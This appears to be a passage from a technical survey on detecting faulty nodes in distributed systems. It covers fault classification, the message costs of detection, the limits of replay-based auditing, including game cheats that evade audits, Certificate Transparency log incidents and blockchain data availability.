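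If D reports 23 and is the only suspect, the fault is ambiguous, because F may have sent 18 and D may have added correctly. If the suspects are D, F and H together, the same 23 is a commission fault, because no execution with all three correct could produce it. The class of a fault therefore depends partly on how precisely the detector has to identify its source.

Now suppose F and H are correct and belong to C, along with K. F sends 7 and H sends 5. If D reports 13, its signed report contradicts the two signed numbers, so D's fault is one of commission. If D reports nothing, the only positive facts are that F sent 7 and H sent 5, which are consistent with an execution in which D later reports 12. Only the negative fact that K never receives a result rules out that execution, so D's silence is an omission fault.

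### The two-worlds argument

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov show that no detector can catch a non-observable fault. They construct two executions that require different verdicts but that the correct nodes cannot tell apart.

Take the collusion in which D reports 13. In the good world, F sends 8, H sends 5, and all four nodes are correct. In the bad world, F sends 7, and F, H and D share their signing keys. They send K exactly the messages it would receive in the good world, in the same order, including their replies to any questions the detector asks.

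K runs a deterministic program on identical inputs, so it issues identical reports in both worlds. In the bad world, completeness requires K to accuse one of the suspects, say D, in every report from some point on. In the good world, accuracy requires K to leave D out of infinitely many reports. Identical reports cannot meet both requirements, so the detector cannot exist.

The full proof also has to handle the case where, in the good world, D forwards to K a message that K itself signed and sent to D. If a different colluder has to supply that message in the bad world, D must first pass it on, because the colluders cannot forge K's signature. The proof therefore adds messages among the colluders. These take time, but K cannot infer anything from the delay because the network is asynchronous.

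The proof for ambiguous faults follows the same steps. In one case, F sends 7, H sends 5, and D falsely reports 23. In the other, F sends 18 instead, and D correctly reports 23. A detector that must catch D has to accuse it permanently in the first case but not in the second, although K sees the same thing in both.

The detector's task is easier if it may name any faulty node among D, F and H. It can require D to attach its whole history to the report, including the signed numbers from F and H. If the history contains an 18 from F, F is faulty, and if it contains 7 and 5, D is faulty. F could be an accomplice and sign an 18 afterwards to cover for D, but K would then have proof against F, and completeness requires naming only one of the suspects.

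*Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pattern of proof to a node that stays silent toward some honest nodes while behaving correctly toward the others. Outsiders cannot distinguish a world in which node q ignores a group of honest nodes from one in which q is honest and the members of that group falsely claim that they heard nothing from it.

The second world is possible only if it has at most f faulty nodes, the maximum the system assumes. So if q is the only faulty node in the first world, it can ignore up to f honest nodes and outsiders can't tell who is lying. With f = 8, eight nodes that complain about q could all be lying, but if nine complain, at least one must be honest. Even nine complaints don't prove q guilty if the network's delay has no known limit, because an honest node may complain about a message that is only late.

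*Bitcoin Staking* (2024) contains a similar argument about Tendermint, a consensus protocol for blockchains. In an "amnesia attack", dishonest participants vote as though they had forgotten their earlier votes. Under partial synchrony, two scenarios with different culprits can look the same to a client that collects the records. Any procedure that identifies the culprits in one scenario could then wrongly identify an honest participant as a culprit in the other.

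### Catching an omission without proving it

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov can count omission faults as detectable because their detector may withdraw an accusation. If D owes K a result, K can accuse D until the result arrives. If D stays silent forever, the accusation stands, which satisfies completeness. If D is correct, its result eventually arrives and K withdraws the accusation, which satisfies accuracy. But K never holds conclusive evidence of a fault, because, as Haeberlen and Kuznetsov write, "there is no self-contained proof of an omission fault".

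In *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* (2022), Civit, Gilbert and colleagues prove more generally that, without synchrony, any accusation a node can never withdraw must rest on a commission fault. Otherwise, the accuser could convict a correct node.

The proof again compares two executions. In the first, suppose K permanently convicts D although D has withheld messages without committing a commission fault. Every message D has sent so far is then consistent with some correct behaviour. In the second execution, D follows that behaviour, sending the same messages as well as the ones it had withheld, but the network delays these extra messages until K has reached its verdict. However carefully K keeps records, they are the same in both executions, so K also convicts D in the second, where D is correct.

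Some commission faults also depend on something not having happened. Civit and colleagues divide commission faults into equivocation, where a node sends messages that no correct node would send together, and evasion, where a node sends a message without having received the messages it depends on. Two conflicting messages are enough to prove equivocation, but evasion is harder to detect because an observer needs to know what the sender had not received. For example, if D reports 12 before H has sent anything, K sees only a plausible sum.

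The remedy is to make D attach the signed numbers it added. A report without them is then incorrect in itself, so the omission is visible in the report. PeerReview similarly requires each RECV entry to contain the sender's authenticator. This remedy cannot work if D never sends the report, because there is no message to check.

The two papers define commission faults slightly differently. If a faulty node sends two conflicting messages but only one reaches a correct node, Civit and colleagues count this as a commission fault, because they define faults from the viewpoint of an observer who sees everything. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov do not, because they classify a fault by what the correct nodes could know.

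### What detection costs

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also calculate how many messages the correct nodes have to send, in the worst case, for each message of the original algorithm. They assume that at most f nodes are faulty, and prove that no detector can do better than the following figures. Here n is the number of nodes, which the paper writes as |N|:

| Task | Messages per original message | With n = 20 and f = 10 |
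|---|---|---|
| Detect commission faults, with or without agreement | f + 2 | 12 |
| Detect omission faults | 3f + 4 | 34 |
| Detect omission faults, with agreement | (n − 1)² | 361 |

Agreement means that if one correct node permanently accuses another node, all correct nodes eventually do so. The first two formulas hold if f + 2 < |N|. The paper proves the lower bound of (|N| − 1)² for f strictly between (|N| − 1)/2 and |N| − 2, which for 20 nodes means 10 to 17 faulty nodes.

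For commission faults, the lower bound comes from an algorithm in which a node must never send the same string to two different nodes. If it does, neither recipient can detect the fault alone, so at least one correct node has to obtain both messages. Since up to f nodes may be faulty, at least f + 1 nodes have to obtain each such pair. It takes the fewest messages to send a copy of every message to the same f + 1 nodes, which makes f + 2 messages counting the original. Recipients cannot reduce this number by collecting several messages before forwarding them, because another message might never arrive and the last batch would then never be sent.

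Omission faults require more messages because a watcher needs information about every message that the correct nodes sent and received. In the paper's example, a node receives numbers and has to reply after every k numbers if their sum is even. A watcher that misses a single number cannot determine whether a reply was due.

A faulty sender could also show a watcher a message that it never sent to the recipient. The watcher might then accuse a correct recipient of ignoring the message. To prevent this, the watcher forwards the message to the recipient, much as PeerReview's witnesses do with a challenge. Each of the f + 1 watchers therefore adds three messages: one from the sender to the watcher, one from the watcher to the recipient, and one back from the recipient to the watcher. With the original message, the total is 1 + 3(f + 1), or 3f + 4.

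### Why agreement on a suspicion costs so much

For commission faults, agreement adds almost no overhead. A watcher that finds a contradiction sends the proof, at most two messages, to every node. Any correct node can check the proof, and it never has to be withdrawn. In a system of 20 nodes, this can happen at most 20 times, so the overhead per message becomes negligible over a long run.

Detecting omission faults can require extra communication after every message. Suppose node a sends node b a PING, which b must answer with a PONG, but the network delays all messages to b. The other 19 nodes can't rule out that b will stay silent forever, so they all have to accuse it. Agreement also requires each of them to make sure the others will accuse b too.

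Since 10 of the 20 nodes may be faulty, a node cannot rely on a majority vote. Each of the 19 nodes other than b has to relay the evidence to the other 18, which takes 19 × 18 = 342 messages. Each also has to forward the PING to b so that b has a chance to clear itself, which takes another 19 messages, for a total of 361.

Then the network delivers the PING, and b answers. The other nodes now have to withdraw their accusations and again make sure that everyone else will too, which takes another 361 messages. The two original messages have led to 722, although b was correct throughout, and the system is back where it started. The network can repeat this after every PING.

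Haeberlen and Kuznetsov suggest that agreement would take fewer messages if most nodes were known to be correct. The nodes could then leave detection to a committee of 2f + 1 nodes and follow its majority. This would take roughly n(2f + 1) messages for each original one, or about 140 with 20 nodes and at most 3 faulty ones, though the paper does not prove this figure.

These numbers also leave out message size. In the detectors that achieve the bounds, each forwarded message contains the sender's complete history so far, so the traffic in bits would grow much faster than the number of messages. The bounds are therefore a better guide to the relative difficulty of the tasks than to the bandwidth an operator would need.

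Designers can save messages by accepting weaker detection guarantees. According to Haeberlen and colleagues, PeerReview's message overhead grows with the square of the number of nodes if it must detect every instance of misbehaviour, but only logarithmically if a high probability of detection is enough. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) suggests saving messages by looking only for faults that violate the purpose of a particular application, so the system would not have to detect a node's harmless departures from its program.

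### The assumptions behind the result

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov do not require their detector to catch nodes that neglect their duties as watchers, and PeerReview has the same gap. Such a requirement would call for a second detector to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on.

The four classes also depend on which facts the nodes can prove. The paper allows evidence only that messages were sent or received, and Haeberlen and Kuznetsov warn that their results may not hold in systems with stronger cryptographic tools or more synchrony. For example, a trusted device could provide evidence that a node had not sent a message.

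Known limits on communication and processing times would help most with silent nodes. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov say that correct nodes could then establish an omission fault in finite time and safely suspect the culprit forever. The two-worlds argument would no longer apply, because the network could not delay D's missing result until after the verdict. *GeoShield* (2025), which detects faults in geographically distributed real-time systems, uses deadlines this way. It defines an omission fault as a failure to deliver a message by its expected deadline, and recipients discard late messages.

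Designers still treat silence separately when the delay has no known limit. *Multimmit* (2026), a protocol for ordering transactions, counts misbehaviour as "provable" if two signed objects contradict each other, for example when one node signs two different blocks for the same position. A junk entry in a leader's proposal is only "attributable". Others can challenge the leader to show the signed header behind the entry, which a correct leader can always do, but a missing answer may only be late. Omission is "not even attributable", because nobody can distinguish it from slowness. The protocol therefore limits the damage from omissions without trying to identify the culprit.

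## 2007 to 2010: Inputs that replay takes on trust

A node can answer every challenge, log every message and still mislead the others by starting from a false input. Replay cannot detect this, because it checks only whether the logged outputs follow from the logged inputs.

Haeberlen and colleagues give two examples in the 2007 PeerReview paper: a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, and a cooperative storage system in which users declare how much space they want to contribute and some declare zero.

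The weather station reports a false wind speed, which anyone with a working instrument nearby can discover, so better evidence can help. The user who declares zero is telling the truth, because he intends to contribute nothing. If the protocol allows zero, he defeats the purpose of the storage system without breaking any of its rules, which Haeberlen and colleagues describe as the difference between the spirit and the letter of the law. The system needs a different rule to prevent this.

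Sometimes this depends on how the designers word the protocol. If it requires users to report how much free space they have, rather than how much they want to share, a user with an empty 500-gigabyte disk who answers zero is lying, like the weather station.

### Where replay begins

PeerReview divides each node into a state machine, which the witnesses replay, and an application, such as a graphical interface, which they do not check. Whatever the application passes to the state machine is an input, and the witnesses have to accept it as logged.

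Designers can put more of the program into the state machine, but then the witnesses see more. For the email system in their 2007 experiments, Haeberlen and colleagues included only the part that stores and finds data in the state machine. They left out the encryption and mail-access software to keep users' email confidential.

Clock times and random numbers are inputs too. A snapshot of a node includes the seed for its random numbers, so replay produces the same ones. Suppose a server draws the winner of a lottery this way and its operator is allowed to choose the seed. The operator can try a thousand seeds in advance and install one that makes a friend win, and the server will still pass every audit.

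### Why no detector can do better

The classification of faults by Haeberlen and Kuznetsov explains why a better detector would not help. In their model, each node has a network interface and a "terminal", which stands for any local input or output that other nodes cannot observe. The node's algorithm is a function α. Given the node's current state and a set of inputs, it determines the new state and the outputs. A node is correct if, at every step k,

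α(σ_(k−1), I_k) = (σ_k, O_k),

where σ is the state, I_k contains the messages and terminal inputs the node receives, and O_k contains what it sends or displays. This condition does not say where a terminal input has to come from. Any input on the algorithm's list of permitted ones will do.

Let e be an execution in which weather station W reads a wind speed of 10 km/h from its sensor but reports 80. W is faulty, because α would have made it report 10. Let e′ be identical to e except that the sensor reading is 80. In e′, W follows its algorithm, and every message is the same as in e.

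Evidence in this model can only show which messages nodes sent or received, so e′ is consistent with everything the correct nodes could know, even if they pool their knowledge. If all the other nodes also followed their algorithms, every node in e′ is correct. The set π(A, φ±(C, e), N) then contains e′, and because it is not empty, the fault is non-observable by definition. The two-worlds argument shows that no detector can exist for such a fault.

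The same construction works whenever some sequence of permitted inputs would have led a correct node to send the same messages in the same order. A lying node must therefore keep its messages consistent with one another. If W reports 80 for one hour and then sends a daily average that no set of readings including an 80 could produce, its messages prove that it is faulty.

If the sensor is broken, or somebody has put a fan in front of it, the terminal input really is 80, so W is correct under the model and there is no fault to detect. The other nodes receive the same report in either case.

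### An excuse written into the log

A node can also use an invented input to make a forbidden act look correct. Suppose the storage server's program accepts a console command, ADD_k, with which an administrator reports that k more units of disk space are available. B has 10 units, grants 5 to C and wants to grant 8 to A as well. Before it does so, B writes an ADD_5 into its log, although nobody has typed anything and there is no new disk. With acknowledgments left out, a witness now gets this result:

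| Entry in B's log | What the reference copy does | Free units |
|---|---|---|
| RECV REQUEST_5 from C | Produces GRANT_5 | 5 |
| SEND GRANT_5 to C | Output matches | 5 |
| CONSOLE ADD_5 | Adds 5 units | 10 |
| RECV REQUEST_8 from A | Produces GRANT_8 | 2 |
| SEND GRANT_8 to A | Output matches | 2 |

B has again promised 13 units out of 10. Replay exposed this in the earlier example, but this time B passes. An ADD_5 doesn't need a client's signature, unlike a RELEASE_5.

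B has to log this excuse before it sends GRANT_8. It cannot insert one when the audit comes, because its authenticator for the grant already commits it to all the earlier entries. The witnesses will therefore catch a server that overcommits because of a bug, but not one that does so on purpose and logs ADD_5 first.

The lie also leaves B's log showing 2 free units. If another client asks for 2, B must either grant them, which brings its promises to 15 units out of 10, or fail an audit once it signs further entries.

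B can just as easily leave out a real command. If an administrator removes a disk and types REMOVE_5, and B drops the entry, B's log is the same as if nobody had typed anything.

### Twenty-six cheats for one game

*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extended replay to a whole computer. An accountable virtual machine is a software imitation of a PC that runs an operating system and all its programs. A monitor underneath it keeps a tamper-evident log of the network messages and also records events that replay could not otherwise reproduce, such as mouse clicks and timer interrupts. An auditor with a copy of the same disk image can then replay everything without the source code.

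This leaves network messages and keyboard and mouse input as the two main sources of outside information. Network messages carry the sender's signature, and the log links each message to the data that entered the virtual machine, so an audit would reveal any change on the way. Keyboard and mouse input has no such protection.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system on Counterstrike, a multiplayer shooting game with many available cheats. They connected three workstations, one for each player, and gave every player the same snapshot of Windows XP with the game installed. Each game lasted at least 30 minutes. Compared with running the game directly on the hardware, the full system reduced the frame rate by about 13 percent, from 158 to 137 frames per second. Most of the loss came from recording events for replay. An audit took about as long as the game itself.

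The snapshot had to block software installation. Otherwise, a player could have downloaded and installed a cheat during the game, and the reference copy would have installed it too, so replay would have shown no mismatch.

The researchers downloaded 26 cheats from discussion forums and examined how each worked. A player would have had to install each one inside the virtual machine, which would make replay fail, so they concluded that an audit could detect all 26. They ran only four, to confirm that the system worked as designed, so the result for the other 22 rests on analysis alone. They chose the four from cheats that did not need OpenGL, a graphics interface their version of the virtual machine software did not support. In each test, one player used a snapshot with the cheat already installed. That player failed the audit every time, and the honest players passed.

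These results apply to the cheats in their 2010 form. The prospects are worse if cheaters can redesign them:

| Cheat | Effect | Can a redesigned version pass an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited ammunition | The player never runs out of bullets | No, because no correct copy of the game fires more bullets than the player has |
| Aimbot | The weapon aims itself exactly at an opponent | Yes, if the aiming enters as mouse movements |
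| Wallhack | The player can see through walls | Possibly, if it runs outside the virtual machine |
| Collusion | Players secretly work together | Yes, replay cannot detect it |

Only 4 of the 26 cheats, like unlimited ammunition, were detectable however they were implemented. In an earlier technical report on the system, Haeberlen and colleagues say that cheaters could in principle re-engineer the other 22 to avoid detection. For example, an aimbot could forge a suitable log or inject fake mouse movements during the game.

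The slides for Haeberlen and colleagues' conference talk show what a forged log might look like. Bob fires at (3,9) and misses Alice. The forged log adds two entries, which move the mouse up an inch and right an inch, so that Bob's shot goes to (2,7) and hits her. Forging the log this way is difficult because it records the exact point in the program's execution at which each input arrived. Bob would have to work out those points for the invented movements and for the events that follow.

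It is easier to inject the movements while the game is running. Haeberlen and colleagues describe an aimbot that runs outside the virtual machine and sends fake input to its USB port. The monitor then records the movements with the correct timing, so Bob doesn't have to forge anything. They also imagine a second computer that watches the screen through a camera and types on the first computer's keyboard with a robot arm.

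They argue that such cheats take far more effort and expertise than existing ones. That is true of building the first one, but players download their cheats from forums, so if somebody published a USB aimbot, other players might need little more than a cable to use it.

### One possible history is enough

The paper guarantees that a full audit will detect any faulty machine. This guarantee does not cover the USB aimbot, because the machine running it is not faulty under the paper's definition. A machine is correct if the reference machine can produce the same network output from the same starting state and network inputs. The definition does not fix the local inputs, so a machine counts as correct if some set of keystrokes and mouse movements would have produced that output.

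According to the proof in the technical report, an auditor could in theory search all possible executions for one that fits the messages. This is impractical because there may be infinitely many, so the audited machine has to supply a matching execution in its log. The logged mouse movements show that a correct execution could have produced Bob's messages, but not that Bob moved the mouse.

This is also why Alice does not have to trust the monitor on Bob's computer. If no correct execution fits his messages, replay fails whatever the monitor writes. But replay can succeed with invented inputs whenever some correct execution does fit them.

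An input can also exploit a bug in the game or the operating system. The reference copy has the same bug, so it reacts the same way and the audit finds no fault. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest running slower security checks during replay, such as taint tracking, which follows data from untrusted sources through a program. These checks can reveal the harm an input did, even if nobody can establish where the input came from.

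### Narrowing the permitted inputs

For the storage system, Haeberlen and colleagues suggest requiring every user to provide a minimum amount of space. If the minimum is 20 gigabytes, declaring zero violates the protocol, and PeerReview can expose users who refuse to store that much. The rule forbids some inputs that were otherwise permitted, which rules out the executions that would have excused the node. The ban on installing software in the Counterstrike snapshot does the same.

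A user with 500 free gigabytes can still declare exactly 20. For the weather station, a limit of 400 km/h would exclude absurd reports, but it would not catch a report of 10 km/h when the wind is blowing at 80. A tighter limit based on the forecast would catch more false reports, but it would also make an honest station look faulty in an unexpected storm. That would be a serious mistake because exposure in PeerReview is permanent.

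### Comparing independent sources

A nearby station can help catch a false weather report. Suppose W reports 80 km/h, and station X, one kilometre away, reports 10. In the 2009 model, this difference is not yet evidence of a fault, because each station may receive any permitted input regardless of what the other receives.

The auditor also needs an assumption about the weather, for example that two working stations this close together never differ by more than 20 km/h. If we count the sensors as parts of the stations, the two signed reports then prove that W or X is faulty, but not which. If a third station, Y, reports 12 and at most one of the three is faulty, the faulty station must be W.

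These conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions. A sudden squall could reach W before it reaches X. X and Y could also agree on a wrong number if they have the same owner or took their readings from the same faulty feed.

Many inputs also have no second source to check them against. An inspector could open B's server and count the disks, but probably nobody except Bob knows whether he moved the mouse himself.

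### Devices that sign their own readings

In the third approach, the input device signs its own data. Haeberlen and colleagues propose keyboards that sign each keystroke, so that an auditor can check it with the keyboard's public key. They expect the hardware to be inexpensive, because people type slowly compared with the speed of a computer.

If mice did the same, the USB aimbot would fail because it would not have the mouse's signing key. The robot arm would still work, since it presses the keys of a genuine keyboard. Signatures alone would also not stop Bob's computer from dropping a keystroke. The keyboard would also have to number its messages, and even then an auditor might not notice if the last few were missing.

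In *Not-a-Bot*, Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2009) had already developed a system that certifies human activity without special keyboards. They wanted to help websites and mail servers distinguish people's requests from the spam, fake clicks and floods of traffic that come from hijacked computers. A small trusted program, the attester, runs separately from the operating system, and a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module protects its integrity. When an application sends an email, for instance, it can have the attester sign a statement that somebody used the keyboard or mouse shortly before.

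Gummadi and colleagues used records of keyboard and mouse activity from 328 people at Intel, and samples of attack traffic, to estimate that the system would remove more than 92 percent of the spam that gets past a well-tuned filter, without blocking any legitimate email. But the attester certifies only that somebody was active at about the right time, not that the person wrote or approved the message. Malware could wait until the user types something and then request a signature for its own email. The system limits this by requiring some time between signatures, which hinders a program that sends thousands of messages but doesn't prevent malware from sending a single false one.

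Mobile phones raised the same problem for other kinds of input. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010) points out that users can easily fabricate sensor readings, for example to claim a false location or alter a photo, and proposes two designs for trustworthy sensors. A patent application that Saroiu and Wolman filed in June 2010 describes one version that needs only a Trusted Platform Module and a virtualized environment, and another in which the sensors sign their own readings.

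Two years later, Liu, Saroiu and colleagues wrote in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* that giving app developers the programming tools and system support they needed to use such readings was still an open problem.

If the sensor signed its readings, W could no longer change a 10 into an 80 without breaking the signature. But the signature covers only what the sensor measured, so the station's owner could still put a fan in front of the sensor and get a signed reading of 80.

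## 2013 to 2018: Signed deadlines and the problem of withheld data

An unanswered request proves little if the node never committed to a deadline. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, requires each log to sign a deadline in advance. If a log misses its deadline, its later signatures can prove that it did.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the bank's domain. If an authority issues a certificate for that domain to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank, and the bank may never find out. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed that browsers reject any certificate that doesn't come with a log's signed promise to publish it. The bank can then watch the logs for certificates it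 didn't request.

### A promise with a date on it

When somebody submits a valid certificate, the log must immediately return a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, gives the usual period as 24 hours. The delay lets a log add new entries later, in batches.

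The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry d, then hashes the results together in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

leaf = SHA-256(0x00 || d)

parent = SHA-256(0x01 || left child || right child)

A change to any entry changes the root. The log regularly signs a tree head, which contains the current time, the number of entries and the root.

Proving that an entry is in the tree takes only a few hashes. Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven entries, d0 to d6. To prove that d3 is included, the log supplies the hash of d2, the joint hash of d0 and d1, and the joint hash of d4 to d6. Anyone can combine these with d3 and compare the result with the signed root. In a log with a billion entries, the proof would need about 30 hashes. Proving that a certificate is absent requires the whole list, because the entries are in order of arrival and the certificate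 could be anywhere.

### How to prove a broken promise

Suppose a log with a 24-hour merge delay promises at 9:00 on Monday to include certificate X, and then loses it. The proof against the log has three parts:

- the signed promise for X, dated Monday at 9:00;
- a tree head that the log signed after the deadline, say on Tuesday at 10:00, with its root and a count of seven entries;
- seven entries that hash to this root, none of which is X.

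Anyone with the log's public key can check the two signatures, recompute the root and look for X. They know exactly what to look for because an entry repeats the timestamp of the promise, according to a reply in *Auditing Logs on a large-scale* (Luis, 2024). The log doesn't sign the entries it sends out, but changing or omitting one would produce a different root, so anyone can supply the list.

The log's omission has become what Haeberlen and Kuznetsov call a commission fault, because no correct log would sign both the promise and that tree head. Slow messages cannot excuse it, because both times come from the log's own clock.

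Using the log's own clock also leaves a loophole. Joyce (2018), in *Maximum Merge Delay*, describes a log that signs a tree head 23 hours and 59 minutes after its promise but keeps it private. Because the rules let a log serve tree heads up to 24 hours old, it could wait until 47 hours and 58 minutes after the promise to publish this one. The certificate would then stay hidden for almost two days, although the log had technically met its deadline. A log could also backdate a tree head after an outage. Joyce therefore argues that the log should have to publish the tree head before the deadline. But nobody signs the time of publication, so an outsider would have to rely on monitors' reports.

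If the log includes X late, the finished log looks normal, because the entry's timestamp shows when the log promised to include X, not when it did. Detecting the delay requires a tree head saved from the time in between. Ayer (2025) had saved one in the case described in *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations*. Entry 115,911,249 of one TrustAsia log had a timestamp of 13 July 2025, but a tree head that the log signed nearly 44 hours later covered only 115,908,250 entries. Since a log can only append, comparing these two numbers was enough to show that the entry was not in that tree, without the full list of entries.

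### Aviator and StartCom

Google runs several logs, and its Chrome team decides which logs the browser trusts. In October 2016, one of Google's logs, Aviator, missed its deadline. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016) reports that Aviator's merge delay rose over three days from about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours. Some high-volume clients had created a large backlog within six hours, without malice, and the log's flood protection had not started when it should have. Five batches in a row included certificates that were already overdue. To let the log catch up, Google's engineers closed one of its two submission interfaces for nearly five hours and the other for one hour.

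The argument was about the penalty, since Google had listed the affected entries and tree heads itself and nobody disputed the violation. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team saw a case for removing Aviator under a zero-tolerance policy, but he noted that the log had eventually included every certificate, at most about 2.2 hours late. Ben Laurie, an author of the 2013 specification, objected that a log facing a flood of certificates must either fall behind or turn some away, and that Chrome's policy forbade both. Sleevi replied that a log could turn submissions away as long as it stayed available 99 percent of the time.

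A month after the incident, Sleevi (2016) announced in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that Chrome would not disqualify Aviator over a single incident. Google's log team agreed to close it to new certificates anyway, so that nobody could accuse Chrome of favouring a Google log. Aviator stopped accepting certificates on 1 December. Its old promises remained valid, but Chrome would disqualify it immediately if any promised certificate was missing from its final tree.

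Chrome was stricter with StartCom's log a year later. Sleevi (2017) reported in *StartCom Log misbehaving* that the log had included some certificates far too late and had never included others. He proposed freezing or disqualifying it, partly because there was "cryptographic evidence of failure", which disputes about uptime usually lack. StartCom itself closed the log to new submissions.

Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service called Cert Spotter, then checked every promise he could find inside publicly logged certificates. He published evidence that StartCom had broken 85 promises from its log. He could prove this only because the promises had been preserved. Certificate authorities often embed promises from several logs in one certificate, so a copy in one log can contain the evidence against another.

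In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025. Ayer classifies all six failures to ever include a promised certificate as fatal to the log, but none of the five missed deadlines. The proof is equally strong in both kinds of case, but it shows only that the log broke its promise. People still had to judge how much harm this did and whether the operator could be trusted in future.

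When a log rejects a certificate, its operator has made no promise to include it and so cannot be caught missing a deadline. This gives operators under pressure a reason to reject submissions. Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo, another log operator, wrote in *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations* (2025) that stricter limits on submissions were "the lesser of two evils" compared with the risk of a missed deadline. Rejection does little harm as long as the submitter can use another log.

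### Signing only after the entry is in the tree

Old-style logs were still losing certificates in 2025. *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reports that an overloaded database dropped submissions after the log had signed promises for them. Ayer lists 23 failures and attributes six to logs that sign promises before merging the certificates. He says four more probably have the same cause. He recommends that a log return no promise until it has signed and stored a tree head that includes the certificate. An overloaded log would then slow down its submitters instead of building up a backlog of promises.

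Sunlight, a newer kind of log software, collects submissions, adds them to the tree once a second and only then returns the signed promises, according to *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*. A submitter waits about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. Logs of this type are called static logs because monitors download them as ordinary files.

DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, announced that Chrome would consider static logs from April 2025 if their maximum merge delay was one minute or less. A log's signed promise to include an entry must also contain the entry's position in the log. This encourages operators to include the entry before signing but doesn't guarantee it, because a log can assign a position and sign the promise before publishing the tree.

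The position also makes a broken promise much easier to prove. If the log's operator has promised to put X at position 5,000, an auditor needs only a later tree head and a short proof that position 5,000 contains something else. If the tree has fewer than 5,000 entries after the deadline, the tree head is enough proof by itself.

DeBlasio (2025) reported in *Discussion* that by November 2025 Chrome accepted static logs from three operators. He proposed that Chrome stop requiring every certificate to have a promise from at least one older-style log. In January 2026, McPherrin (2026) announced in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older-style logs for 2025. The period in which a log can lose a promised certificate has thus shrunk from a day to a minute or less, and to nothing if the log actually signs the promise only after recording the certificate.

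### A tree head without its entries

Even a log that includes every certificate before signing can withhold its entries. Suppose it signs a tree head for seven entries but returns an error whenever a monitor requests the fifth. The monitor then has a root but not the complete list of entries it covers, much like a PeerReview witness whose audit challenge goes unanswered. It can neither prove that X is missing nor find out what the fifth entry is. Laurie and colleagues say that monitors should treat entries that stay unavailable "for an extended period" as misbehaviour, but don't specify how long that is.

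In 2018, DigiCert's log Yeti2018 signed its tree heads on time, but monitors had trouble getting the entries. Some recorded an outage of more than 24 hours and others did not. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert said that download requests had jumped from about 10 an hour to 600,000. He asked whether blocking the sender would make the log count as unavailable to that monitor.

In the same discussion, Alex Cohn described how a malicious log could exploit the uncertainty. It could include a fraudulent certificate, prove this to anyone who asked, and return errors only to monitors that publish what they download. The proof of inclusion wouldn't help the bank, because the bank would have to know about the certificate before it could ask for the proof. Joyce replied that Google's own tools download and publish all entries, but had not yet started doing so for Yeti.

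Chrome now treats failures of availability and correctness differently. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) summarizes its policy as 99 percent availability and 100 percent correctness, and a missed merge deadline counts as a correctness failure. The split makes sense because a log's signatures can prove most violations of correctness, while Chrome judges availability from its own monitor's measurements. Outsiders cannot verify those measurements afterwards, so everyone has to trust Chrome to judge an outage fairly.

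### Two stories that look the same afterwards

A public blockchain has no browser maker to settle such disputes. Its participants also can't wait days for an answer, because they have to decide quickly whether to build on a new block of transactions.

A block's producer publishes a short header that contains a Merkle root of the transactions. Full nodes download all the transactions and check them. Light clients, such as a wallet on a phone, download only the headers. If the producer includes an invalid transaction, a full node can warn the light clients with a fraud proof, a small piece of the block that anyone can check. But if the producer publishes the header and hides the transactions, full nodes don't have the data to build a fraud proof.

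A full node could raise an alarm about the missing data. The trouble is that the producer can then release it:

| | Hiding producer | Lying accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The producer publishes the header and hides some data | The producer publishes the header and all the data |
| Tuesday | The accuser truthfully reports missing data | The accuser falsely reports missing data |
| Wednesday | The producer releases the rest | Nothing needs to change |
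| What a latecomer finds on Thursday | A header, an alarm and complete data | A header, an alarm and complete data |

Nodes that tried to download the data on Tuesday could tell whether it was available, but they cannot prove it to a node that arrived later. Here again, the evidence is the same in both cases.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, explains in *A note on data availability and erasure coding* why paying accusers doesn't solve the problem of withheld data. The blockchain cannot distinguish true accusations from false ones, so it has to pay the accuser the same amount in both cases. If accusers earn a reward, anyone can make money by accusing honest producers. If they neither gain nor lose, an attacker can raise endless false alarms for free, and the other nodes have to download a block to check each one.

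If accusers pay a fine, honest ones lose money whenever a producer hides data and releases it after they raise the alarm. If the fine is 1 coin and the honest accusers have 50 coins between them, they can't afford another alarm after 50 rounds, and the producer can hide the next block's data permanently. Fining the producer instead would let liars take money from honest producers. Fining both would let anyone destroy a rival's coin by giving up one of their own.

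### Asking for random pieces

Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018), in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs*, avoid having to judge the accusation by having each light client ask the network for a few randomly chosen pieces of the block and accept the block only if it receives them all. Every piece comes with hashes that link it to the header, so the producer can't substitute invented data.

Random checks alone would not be enough. A producer could hide only the one piece of a 4,096-piece block that contains a transaction stealing somebody's money, and a client that asks for 15 random pieces would have about a 0.4 percent chance of noticing.

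The producer therefore has to add redundancy with an erasure code. In a Reed–Solomon code, the k original pieces determine a polynomial of degree less than k, and the producer calculates its value at another k points. Any k of the resulting 2k pieces are enough to recover the polynomial and the original data. To hide even one original piece, the producer now has to withhold more than half of the 2k pieces.

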